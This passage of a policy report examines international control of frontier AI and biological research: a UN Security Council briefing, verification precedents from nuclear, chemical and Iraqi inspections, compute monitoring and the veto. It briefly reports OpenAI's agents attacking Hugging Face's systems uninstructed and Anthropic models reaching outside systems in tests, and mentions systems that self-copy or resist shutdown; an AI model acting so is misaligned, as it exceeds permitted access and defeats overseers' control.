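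Four outsiders briefed the members: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which is also a leading American developer, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio told them that "the dangers are real and imminent", The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to go fast, saying that their own choices had created the race.

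Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and dpa-AFX (2026) reported a range of proposals. They would take effect at very different stages:

| Proposal | Who made it | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | When somebody uses a system |
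| Better reporting of AI incidents | All four speakers | After something has gone wrong |
| Common standards for testing | Amodei and Altman | Usually before release |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Before release, or before training if governments so chose |
| No building without strong evidence of safety | Altman | During development |

Amodei offered a ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. By itself the ban would add little, because the BWC already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method and resolution 1540 already requires them to outlaw private attempts. It would achieve more if it obliged governments to make developers test whether their models could help someone make these weapons. The ban might still be a sensible first step, because no government could easily defend voting against it.

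Altman's principle would restrict research the most. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This would be a weak restraint unless an independent body, rather than the company itself, judged the evidence.

### What the governments said

The United States rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or to "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX. He added that even dialogue must not drift towards such structures. The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that he wanted to encourage AI and keep America's lead over China.

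China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and called for more open-source development. These aims conflict to some extent. The Panel notes that a developer can do almost nothing to stop people misusing a model once it has published the weights. But wide access can also help with defence. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

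Britain and France wanted governments to set common rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, argued that governments could not rely on the industry to keep people safe, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Russia, the remaining permanent member of the Security Council, later sponsored the General Assembly draft on the UN's role in AI governance.

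Poorer countries objected more to having no part in writing global rules than to the rules themselves. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards others had designed, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. A rule that froze the present distribution of AI would probably meet the same objection.

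The meeting was a briefing, so members did not vote. The Council debated AI again on 24 November. It still has no resolution that limits AI research, and American opposition alone would be enough to block one.

### Can governments control what they do not understand?

Kratsios defended the American position to the Council by saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted UN bodies to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. His argument has some merit, because rules written without understanding the technology could easily ban harmless work and miss dangerous work. The Panel itself found that most governments lack the technical staff to assess frontier AI, and that methods of testing it are underdeveloped.

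Guterres had said almost the same thing in July to support the opposite conclusion. When the Scientific Panel, whose appointment the United States had voted against, released its report that month, he said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." He presented the report as a way for every government to gain that understanding.

This reply is good but partial, because the Panel depends on what others disclose. For its September brief, it could use accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. If a dangerous experiment stays on a company's own computers, the Panel may not hear of it.

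Uncertainty about a severe danger can be a reason for stricter limits. WHO restricted work on the smallpox virus without knowing how likely another escape was. Better science also might not change the American position, since Trump and Kratsios oppose restraint partly because they want the United States to stay ahead.

### Calls for red lines

Red lines are limits that no developer or user may cross, whatever the benefits. Guterres and the UN's human rights chief have both asked for them. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later joined the Panel, launched an appeal at the General Assembly. In it, more than 200 scientists and public figures urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any.

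In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, and Guterres noted their call to explore a new international institution. But governments that support oversight do not always support restraint. President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that governments must be able to audit AI models and that France intends to compete in the race to build them, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

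Many proposed red lines concern finished products. Speakers at the Global Dialogue raised them in the session on human rights, alongside discrimination, threats to privacy and unsafe AI companions for children. Limits on finished products could prevent serious harm but would not slow the development of more capable systems.

A red line for research is harder to write. If governments forbade anyone to create a system that copies itself without permission or resists being switched off, developers might not know in advance which training run would break the rule. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody at the company had instructed them to. A workable rule would have to rely on things developers can know beforehand, such as how much compute they plan to use, which tests they have run and whether the system can reach the internet.

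### Research inside AI companies

Rules on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was still training and testing its agents. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic has reported that its models reached other organisations' real systems four times during similar tests.

Companies can also use models that they never release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a model called Mythos, which had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Withholding such a model prevents some misuse, but the company's staff can still use it, and somebody might steal it. Strict rules on release could make the problem worse if they led companies to keep their most capable systems private for longer, since few outsiders could examine them.

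One important way developers use AI internally is for AI research. The Panel reported in July that developers were using AI to generate 75% of their new code. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel described these results as a lower bound because AI had improved since the tests.

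Faster coding may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because writing code is only one part of research and companies still need chips and time to run their experiments. But some forecasters expect a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the development of its successor. A company might then train several generations of a system between public releases, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover the unreleased ones.

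Controls on internal research also have drawbacks. Regulators can examine a released product much more easily than an experiment, and some experiments that look alarming are safety research. For example, scientists may provoke a model into deceiving them to learn how to detect deception. A general ban would stop this work too. Requiring certain tests before a company connects a new model to the internet or lets it work on its successor would do less damage, but a government could enforce that requirement only if it knew the model existed.

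## Inspecting laboratories and data centres

A government that gave up a line of research would want evidence that its rivals had given it up too. Verifying this usually takes four steps. Each state declares its relevant sites, materials and activities. Inspectors monitor those sites from a distance, using cameras, seals, satellite images and trade records. They visit some of the sites and compare what they see with the declaration. Finally, somebody judges whether any discrepancy is a clerical error or a sign of cheating. That judgement is partly political, because an inspectorate usually reports to a board of governments.

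A declaration is useful even when it is false, because it gives inspectors something to disprove. A single invoice may be enough.

An activity is easier to check if it needs a material with few other uses, as a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It is also easier to check if the site is too large to hide, or if inspectors have only a few places to look. WHO can inspect research on live smallpox virus because all the authorised work takes place in two laboratories.

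### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA runs the best-developed inspection system, known as safeguards. The agency uses declarations, measurements and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities.

Most of this work is a form of bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium that should be there with what they can measure:

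material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be close to zero, but measurements are never perfect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handled 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which can show that somebody has moved material even when the figures look right.

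Checking a state's records does not reveal material it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a site where the IAEA was already inspecting other buildings. The agency's governors responded with a stronger agreement that states could choose to sign, set out in the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

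The Additional Protocol is an important precedent because it requires states to declare some research that uses no nuclear material. A state must describe any such research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, and report where it takes place. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide this information, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. Basic science is exempt. The protocol also requires declarations about industries that supply a nuclear programme, such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that the drafters chose these activities because they are chokepoints in the fuel cycle.

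Declared research is not open to routine inspection because, under the protocol, the IAEA may not check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit a declared research site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with 24 hours' notice and after the state has had a chance to explain. The notice can be as short as two hours for a building on a nuclear site that they are already visiting. The state may also arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment, provided that the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. A treaty on biology or AI could borrow most of these rules.

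By the end of June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2024, 137 of these states had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The agency had not finished assessing those 61 states, so the narrower conclusion does not imply that they were cheating, but it shows that ruling out hidden work takes much longer than checking declared work.

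The system also depends on access. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspectors then monitored the programme for more than twenty years, but they lost access to its main sites when Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA told its members that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*).

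The inspectors had still not returned by 13 November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Iran said the security situation ruled out even talks about resuming inspections, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. Enriched uranium is one of the easiest things to verify, yet the IAEA cannot find Iran's without Iran's help. Other governments may have noticed that opening sites to inspectors did not protect those sites from attack.

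### Inspecting chemical plants

Chemical weapons are harder to check, because many of their ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. States declare the plants that make or use more than set amounts of them, and OPCW inspectors visit some of these plants. The OPCW can also investigate alleged attacks, as it did in Syria. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW copied much of its design from the IAEA.

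On paper the convention goes further than nuclear safeguards. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. But no government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies knew, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

The convention also lets a laboratory make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, for medical or scientific purposes without declaring it. This exemption is reasonable for chemicals because an army would need tonnes of them, but a similar exemption for contagious viruses would make no sense, since one infected worker could start an outbreak.

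### Iraq's hidden biological programme

International inspectors have monitored a country's biological laboratories only once. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, along with "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities", and declare them all within 15 days. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had complied.

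Later resolutions added to these powers. In August 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to answer inspectors' questions fully and promptly. In October, through Resolution 715, it approved a long-term monitoring plan that let UNSCOM keep choosing new sites to inspect or fly over.

Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme. It claimed that ten people at a single site had done a little research between 1986 and 1990 and written ten papers. UNSCOM had few resources and gave priority to chemical weapons and missiles, which Iraq had admitted having. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* describes how inspectors visited nearly 80 facilities over several years, from breweries to university laboratories, and found very little firm evidence. During this time Iraq was expanding Al Hakam, its main germ factory, which it described as an animal feed plant.

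The breakthrough came from records of Iraq's purchases. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, an American scientists' group, UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to match Iraq's known purchases with their declared uses. In December it asked several governments about sales to Iraq. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Israel supplied papers on 10 tons of growth media that a British company had sold.

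Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use them to diagnose infections. In its April report to the Council, UNSCOM (1995) explained why Iraq's purchases could not have been for hospitals:

- Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply of a product with a guarantee of four or five years.
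- The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less, because the contents spoil soon after opening.
- The types that Iraq had bought were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and did not include those that hospitals used most.

Inspectors could find only 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the media and the records. It produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. The plant at Al Hakam was also suspicious, because its air filters suited work with infectious organisms rather than animal feed, and Iraq had lied to a supplier about where a fermenter was going.

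On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied putting any germs into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that on 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq later changed the number of bombs to 157. On 20 August inspectors took possession of a large cache of documents. According to Iraq's new account, Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

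UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* shows that Iraq admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamel defected, though people sometimes credit him with exposing it. The purchase records had already made Iraq's denials untenable, and it hoped that a confession would help to end the sanctions. After Kamel left, Iraq, fearing what he might reveal, disclosed the weapons and a much larger programme. SIPRI pointed out that Iraq had kept that programme secret through four years of inspections.

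### From detection to monitoring

UNSCOM began full biological monitoring in April 1995. By October its list contained 79 sites, only five of which were known to have played a significant part in the weapons programme. Another 35 were universities and research centres, and 13 were breweries, distilleries and dairies, which use equipment that could also grow bacteria. Inspectors recorded the equipment at each site, and Iraq had to report when it moved or modified any. A team based in Baghdad made more than 150 visits in about six months, mostly without warning, and 22 cameras watched the three most sensitive sites. In 1996 Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision.

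Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped run the biological weapons monitoring system in Iraq, considered unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors its most powerful tool. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarises her conclusion that the monitoring deterred Iraq from resuming prohibited work. She is not a neutral judge, but nobody has found evidence that such work took place at the monitored sites between 1995 and 1998.

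UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, amid disputes over access and accusations that it was helping American intelligence. The following month, it reported that it still could not verify that Iraq's biological declaration was complete. Its successor, UNMOVIC, worked in Iraq for less than four months before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was again making biological and chemical weapons.

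They were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq after the invasion and published its findings in 2004. *Biological Warfare*, one part of its report, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had abandoned the programme in late 1995. The group found no sign of a new programme after 1996.

The finding suggests that inspections achieved more than most critics believed at the time. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent. But inspections were only one of the pressures on Iraq. Sanctions had ruined its economy, and the Iraq Survey Group thought the government gave up the biological programme partly because discovery would have made sanctions relief less likely.

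Iraq had also made it almost impossible to prove that it had disarmed, because it secretly destroyed the weapons and many of the records. Inspectors could not tell whether a missing bomb had been destroyed or hidden, and foreign governments assumed that unaccounted-for weapons still existed. Even the Iraq Survey Group, supported by an occupying army, could not account for up to 25 of the 157 bombs. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes, invited inspectors in and had their declarations accepted. Any control on research will leave some questions open, so the parties to an agreement need to decide in advance how much doubt they will tolerate.

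The most worrying discovery for research controls was a group of laboratories in the Baghdad area that belonged to Iraq's security services. Iraq had never declared them, and neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew about them. Scientists there had studied poisons for assassinations until the mid-1990s. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of a link to military weapons, but some of the equipment could have supported work on them. UNSCOM missed these laboratories despite its unusual powers, so inspectors with ordinary powers would probably miss more.

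The Council had forced Iraq, a defeated country, to let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and UNMOVIC doubted that other inspectorates would receive the same power. It also found that inspections work only while the Council's permanent members support them, because Iraq exploited every disagreement among those members. Unlike UNMOVIC, which hired its own staff, its predecessor UNSCOM borrowed most of its staff from governments. This got UNSCOM started quickly but made it look like an instrument of the United States.

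### Why biology is hard to inspect

Purchase records exposed Iraq's weapons programme because it had bought tonnes of material for large-scale production. An experiment to make a virus spread more easily would need only ordinary incubators, some cells or animals, and a few trained people, and the result would fit in a vial. Even production can be small in scale; in 1988, eight Iraqis made botulinum toxin for the programme with a single 450-litre fermenter.

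Records of stored material are little help either. Inspectors can notice a missing kilogram of plutonium by checking the accounts, but a scientist who takes a drop of virus can replace it by growing more. Inspectors would have to find out what people were doing and why, which ordinary equipment does not reveal.

Trade secrets also make inspection harder. A pharmaceutical company's strains and production methods may be both its most valuable property and what an inspector most needs to see. The United States objected to the failed BWC protocol partly because of concern about such secrets. Managed access would help with some visits, since an inspector can check a laboratory's safety equipment without learning its production methods. It would help less if the inspector needed to establish what those methods were used to make.

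Suppose that a treaty covers 1,000 declared laboratories, one of which is breaking the rules, and that inspectors visit 50 at random each year. The offender has a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one visit in ten years. If a visit reveals the offence only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 2.5% a year and 22% over ten years.

| Inspection plan | Chance of detection in one year | Chance in ten years |
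|---|---|---|
| 50 random visits; a visit always reveals the offence | 5% | 40% |
| 50 random visits; a visit reveals it half the time | 2.5% | 22% |
| 50 visits among the 100 most suspicious laboratories, including the offender; a visit reveals it half the time | 25% | 94% |
| Any number of visits to declared laboratories; the offender is undeclared | 0% | 0% |

A 22% chance of exposure might deter a university or a company, which could lose its funding or its licence. It would be less likely to deter a government that expected no serious punishment. The 22% figure also covers ten years, so it overstates the risk for a one-year experiment. Scientists who cleaned the laboratory and stopped after a year would face a risk of about 2.5%.

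More visits would help, but they would be expensive. UNSCOM visited its Iraqi sites nearly four times a year on average. At that rate, 1,000 laboratories would need about 3,800 visits a year, more than all the IAEA's field activities in 2024. Better information would be cheaper. If intelligence, purchase records or a worried employee could narrow the search to 100 laboratories, the same 50 visits would probably catch the offender within a few years. Orders for synthetic DNA might be particularly useful, since there are fewer innocent reasons to buy genes from a dangerous virus than an incubator, although laboratories that can make their own DNA would leave no such record.

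### Checking chips and data centres

Frontier AI training is easier to find than dangerous biology because it needs so much specialised hardware. A cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips, with its cooling, draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Such a site needs large power lines and is clearly visible in satellite images. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments also have few suppliers to monitor.

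According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors looking for undeclared computing would have to account for the work done at known data centres and show that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large collection of scattered chips.

A register of chips would help inspectors search for hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the key companies in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. If inspectors knew how many chips each factory had made and where they had gone, they could look for missing ones much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium. But companies have already sold millions of chips, and smugglers have moved some of them across borders, so a new register would start with large gaps. UNSCOM had a similar problem in Iraq, where it could not monitor equipment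 confidently until it knew what the country already owned.

At a known data centre, inspectors could count the chips and install ordinary cameras of their own to check that nobody removed, added or altered any. This has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Under the START I treaty, Wasil and colleagues explain, American and Soviet inspectors could be stationed permanently at some of each other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

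Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously measure each declared cluster's power use, heat and network activity. It would also let them limit the speed of connections between chips. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly, whereas answering users' questions generally needs less communication. The distinction is becoming less clear because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and learn from the results, which looks much like ordinary use.

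Inspectors could also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code used in between. An inspector would choose some intervals, rerun them on trusted chips and see whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a skilled cheat might hide changes within that margin.

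Reruns cannot reveal a training run that the developer left out of its records. To find one, inspectors would compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done, estimated partly from power meters. If the estimate was 100 units of work and the declared jobs added up to 80, the developer would have to explain the other 20, as Iraq had to explain its missing growth media. Power use is only a rough guide, because chips can use a lot of electricity while working inefficiently, and a developer could pass off hidden training as waste.

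Some of these methods are ready to use and others are still research:

| Method | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use, though not for an AI treaty | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Ordinary technology; needs access | A state can refuse entry or hide a site |
| International chip register | Technically feasible, but none exists | Chips already sold, and smuggling |
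| Network taps and power sensors that identify types of work | Sensors exist; reliable identification is research | A developer may disguise the work |
| Reruns of declared training | Research; unproven for treaty inspections at frontier scale | Access to code, data and model weights |
| Chips that securely log their own activity | Some security features exist; a treaty-grade log is research | Tampering, and older chips without the features |

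Secrecy is an even greater obstacle to inspecting AI than to inspecting biology. To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the code, the data and the model's weights, which a rival could copy in full. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the analysis on physically secured chips, so that inspectors could learn the result without seeing the material behind it. The United States and China would both have to trust these chips, and each would probably suspect the other of tampering with them. The accusations of spying against UNSCOM would make both governments more cautious.

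Even perfect records of computing use would not show whether an AI system was dangerous. Inspectors could have learned from such records how many chips OpenAI was using in the summer of 2026, but not that its agents were about to break into Hugging Face. They would also need to see test results and incident reports, or run their own tests.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

A limit on compute restricts an AI system's abilities only indirectly. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations, so a limit that stops a dangerous system today may permit it later.

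If the number of chips needed to train a system of a given ability in a given time halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be visible from space, but 100 chips would fit in a single room and be almost as hard for inspectors to find as a small biology laboratory. The real rate is uncertain and may vary between abilities, but any steady decline would eventually have the same effect. Faster chips would shorten the time further.

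Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year or two. This would keep the rule roughly in line with the danger, but each cut would subject more universities and businesses to inspection, most of them doing harmless work. The draft treaty's restrictions on chips and their connections might keep compliance verifiable for longer, since they apply to hardware as well as to individual training runs, but they would become more intrusive as smaller clusters grew more capable.

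Governments might try to restrict research on efficient algorithms instead, but compliance would be extremely hard to verify. A researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard and try it on a few chips, and the finished method may be a few pages of code that anyone can copy. A compute limit is therefore most useful for gaining time, and it gains less if AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms.

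### What inspectors could verify today

With full access, inspectors could now verify a cap on the number of advanced chips at large, known data centres with fairly high confidence. They could verify a complete pause even more easily, because an idle cluster uses little power and they would not have to distinguish one kind of program from another. They could check a rule that allowed some training and banned the rest much less reliably until researchers have shown that the necessary tools work against developers who try to cheat. Satellite images and supply records would probably reveal a hidden cluster as large as today's largest, but could easily miss one with a few thousand chips.

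In biology, inspectors can reliably check safety at a declared laboratory, as WHO does for smallpox. They would also have a reasonable chance of detecting large-scale production of a biological weapon if they could see purchase records and visit sites without notice. UNSCOM took four years to detect such production in Iraq, under conditions that no powerful state would accept voluntarily. A small team altering a virus, or trying to build a mirror bacterium, could probably finish its work undetected unless one of its members revealed it.

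## The veto, and enforcement against a state that refuses

Suppose inspectors found a government running a forbidden experiment, and the government refused to stop. The treaty's members could suspend the state's privileges or expel it, but only the Security Council can order every country to cut off trade with it or authorise the use of force. Whether the Council could act would depend on the voting rules in Article 27 of the UN Charter.

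### Nine votes and no veto

Each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote. Nine votes from any members are enough for a procedural decision, such as adopting an agenda. Any other decision also needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass, although read strictly, this wording would require all five to vote in favour. In January 2020 the Council adopted a resolution on aid to Syria although four of the five abstained, according to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

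Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council considers how to settle it peacefully. This duty does not extend to sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. Members have often ignored the duty even where it seemed to apply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance. Eleven members voted for the draft resolution, but the United States vetoed it.

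The number of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect, because governments often drop a proposal once a permanent member says it will vote against it.

### Which research the veto protects

The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, can each veto any measure against their own companies. Britain, France and Russia can do the same for their smaller AI industries. All five also have advanced biological laboratories.

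A permanent member can also protect other countries. Russia and China have shielded Iran and North Korea from some of the Council's scrutiny, and the United States has often vetoed resolutions critical of Israel, which has an advanced biotechnology industry. None of these cases concerned dangerous experiments, but a government that expects similar protection for a laboratory has less reason to fear the Council.

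The Council could in principle coerce the many countries that have capable biologists but no veto. Its most intrusive inspections, in Iraq, followed a war in which the permanent members were broadly on the same side. Council enforcement is therefore most credible against isolated countries, which do very little of the world's frontier AI research.

### The deadlock over the next Secretary-General

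Council members are currently struggling to agree on a much simpler question. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The General Assembly appoints his successor, but only on the Council's recommendation, which needs nine votes and no veto. Members first test opinion in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or no opinion. Coloured ballots distinguish the permanent members' votes from the others. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for the tenth poll, on 30 November:

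| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had two more votes than she needed, but either of the permanent members opposing her could end her candidacy. The Council had held no further poll by 5 December. NBNow's *Sucesor de Guterres* points out that a "discourage" vote is a warning and not yet a veto. Governments can also change their minds. Three permanent members had discouraged Nusseibeh on 20 November, but only one did ten days later.

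The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all fifteen Security Council members wanted to choose the next Secretary-General this year, but that they might have to make contingency plans. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the Charter has no rule for that situation. The Council will probably agree on somebody eventually. In 1981 China repeatedly blocked a third term for Kurt Waldheim, and the Council settled on a compromise candidate that December. Members can replace one candidate with another, but they would have less room to compromise over whether a particular laboratory or data centre must close.

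### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The BWC also relies mainly on the Council for enforcement. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Council under Article VI. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. No party used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories.

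Russia had first made the accusation in March, shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both accused governments denied it, and the UN's disarmament office repeatedly said it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Consultations in Geneva in September ended without agreement on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). Russia then proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would report by 30 November.

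On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that the three negative votes were not vetoes, because the proposal would have fallen short of the nine votes it needed even without them.

Most members objected to the evidence. Norway's delegate said that the documents were mainly Russia's own assertions and conclusions, and that they suggested the laboratories' work with the United States was peaceful. China's delegate replied that some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). The verbatim record, the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), shows that Mexico was willing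 in principle for the Council to investigate such a complaint. But its delegate argued that no state should be both judge and jury, and that 28 days was too short. He recommended UNMOVIC, the Council's former inspectorate in Iraq, as a better model.

On this evidence, the Council was probably right to refuse, and the veto did not decide the result. But a well-founded complaint would have faced the same obstacles. If Russia had persuaded nine members, the United States could still have vetoed the investigation, and Russia could veto an investigation of its own laboratories. The proposed commission would also have been made up of governments, including the accuser and one of the accused. The BWC has no inspectors who could have examined the laboratories first and given the Council an independent account.

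Norway's delegate said that the Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks must stay independent of the Council and its veto. The Mechanism can already send experts without the Council's permission, but not to a laboratory merely because it seems suspicious.

### How the North Korea panel ended

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 because of its nuclear weapons programme. In 2009 it set up a panel of eight experts to study how countries were applying the sanctions and how North Korea was evading them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, and the Council did so unanimously for 14 years.

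On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew the mandate again. China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft, so the panel closed at the end of April. The Russian delegate said that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and that the experts recycled biased information from the West. He also complained that the sanctions had no end date. South Korea's delegate said that during the negotiations Russia had asked for all the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them.

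The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) records another explanation from the American delegate, who said the panel had begun over the previous year to report on Russia's own violations. Britain and South Korea accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia's complaint about permanent sanctions was not frivolous, and China shared it. But closing the panel removed investigators who were looking into Russia's conduct, and did nothing to ease the sanctions for ordinary North Koreans.

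The sanctions themselves remain in force, as Lederer (2024) reported. They have no end date, so the United States can keep them in place by vetoing any decision to lift them. Russia could end the panel by vetoing its renewal, because the panel's mandate did have an end date. The veto therefore helps whichever side benefits if the Council does nothing.

If an inspectorate for dangerous research had a permanent mandate and its own budget, a government that disliked its findings would have to win a vote to close it down. If it needed the Security Council's approval every year, one permanent member could veto its renewal just as inspectors found something. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to monitor North Korea in October 2024, but it cannot speak for the whole UN.

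### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with the same problem by changing what would happen if the Council did nothing. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore included a snapback clause. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, quote the procedure, which had five steps:

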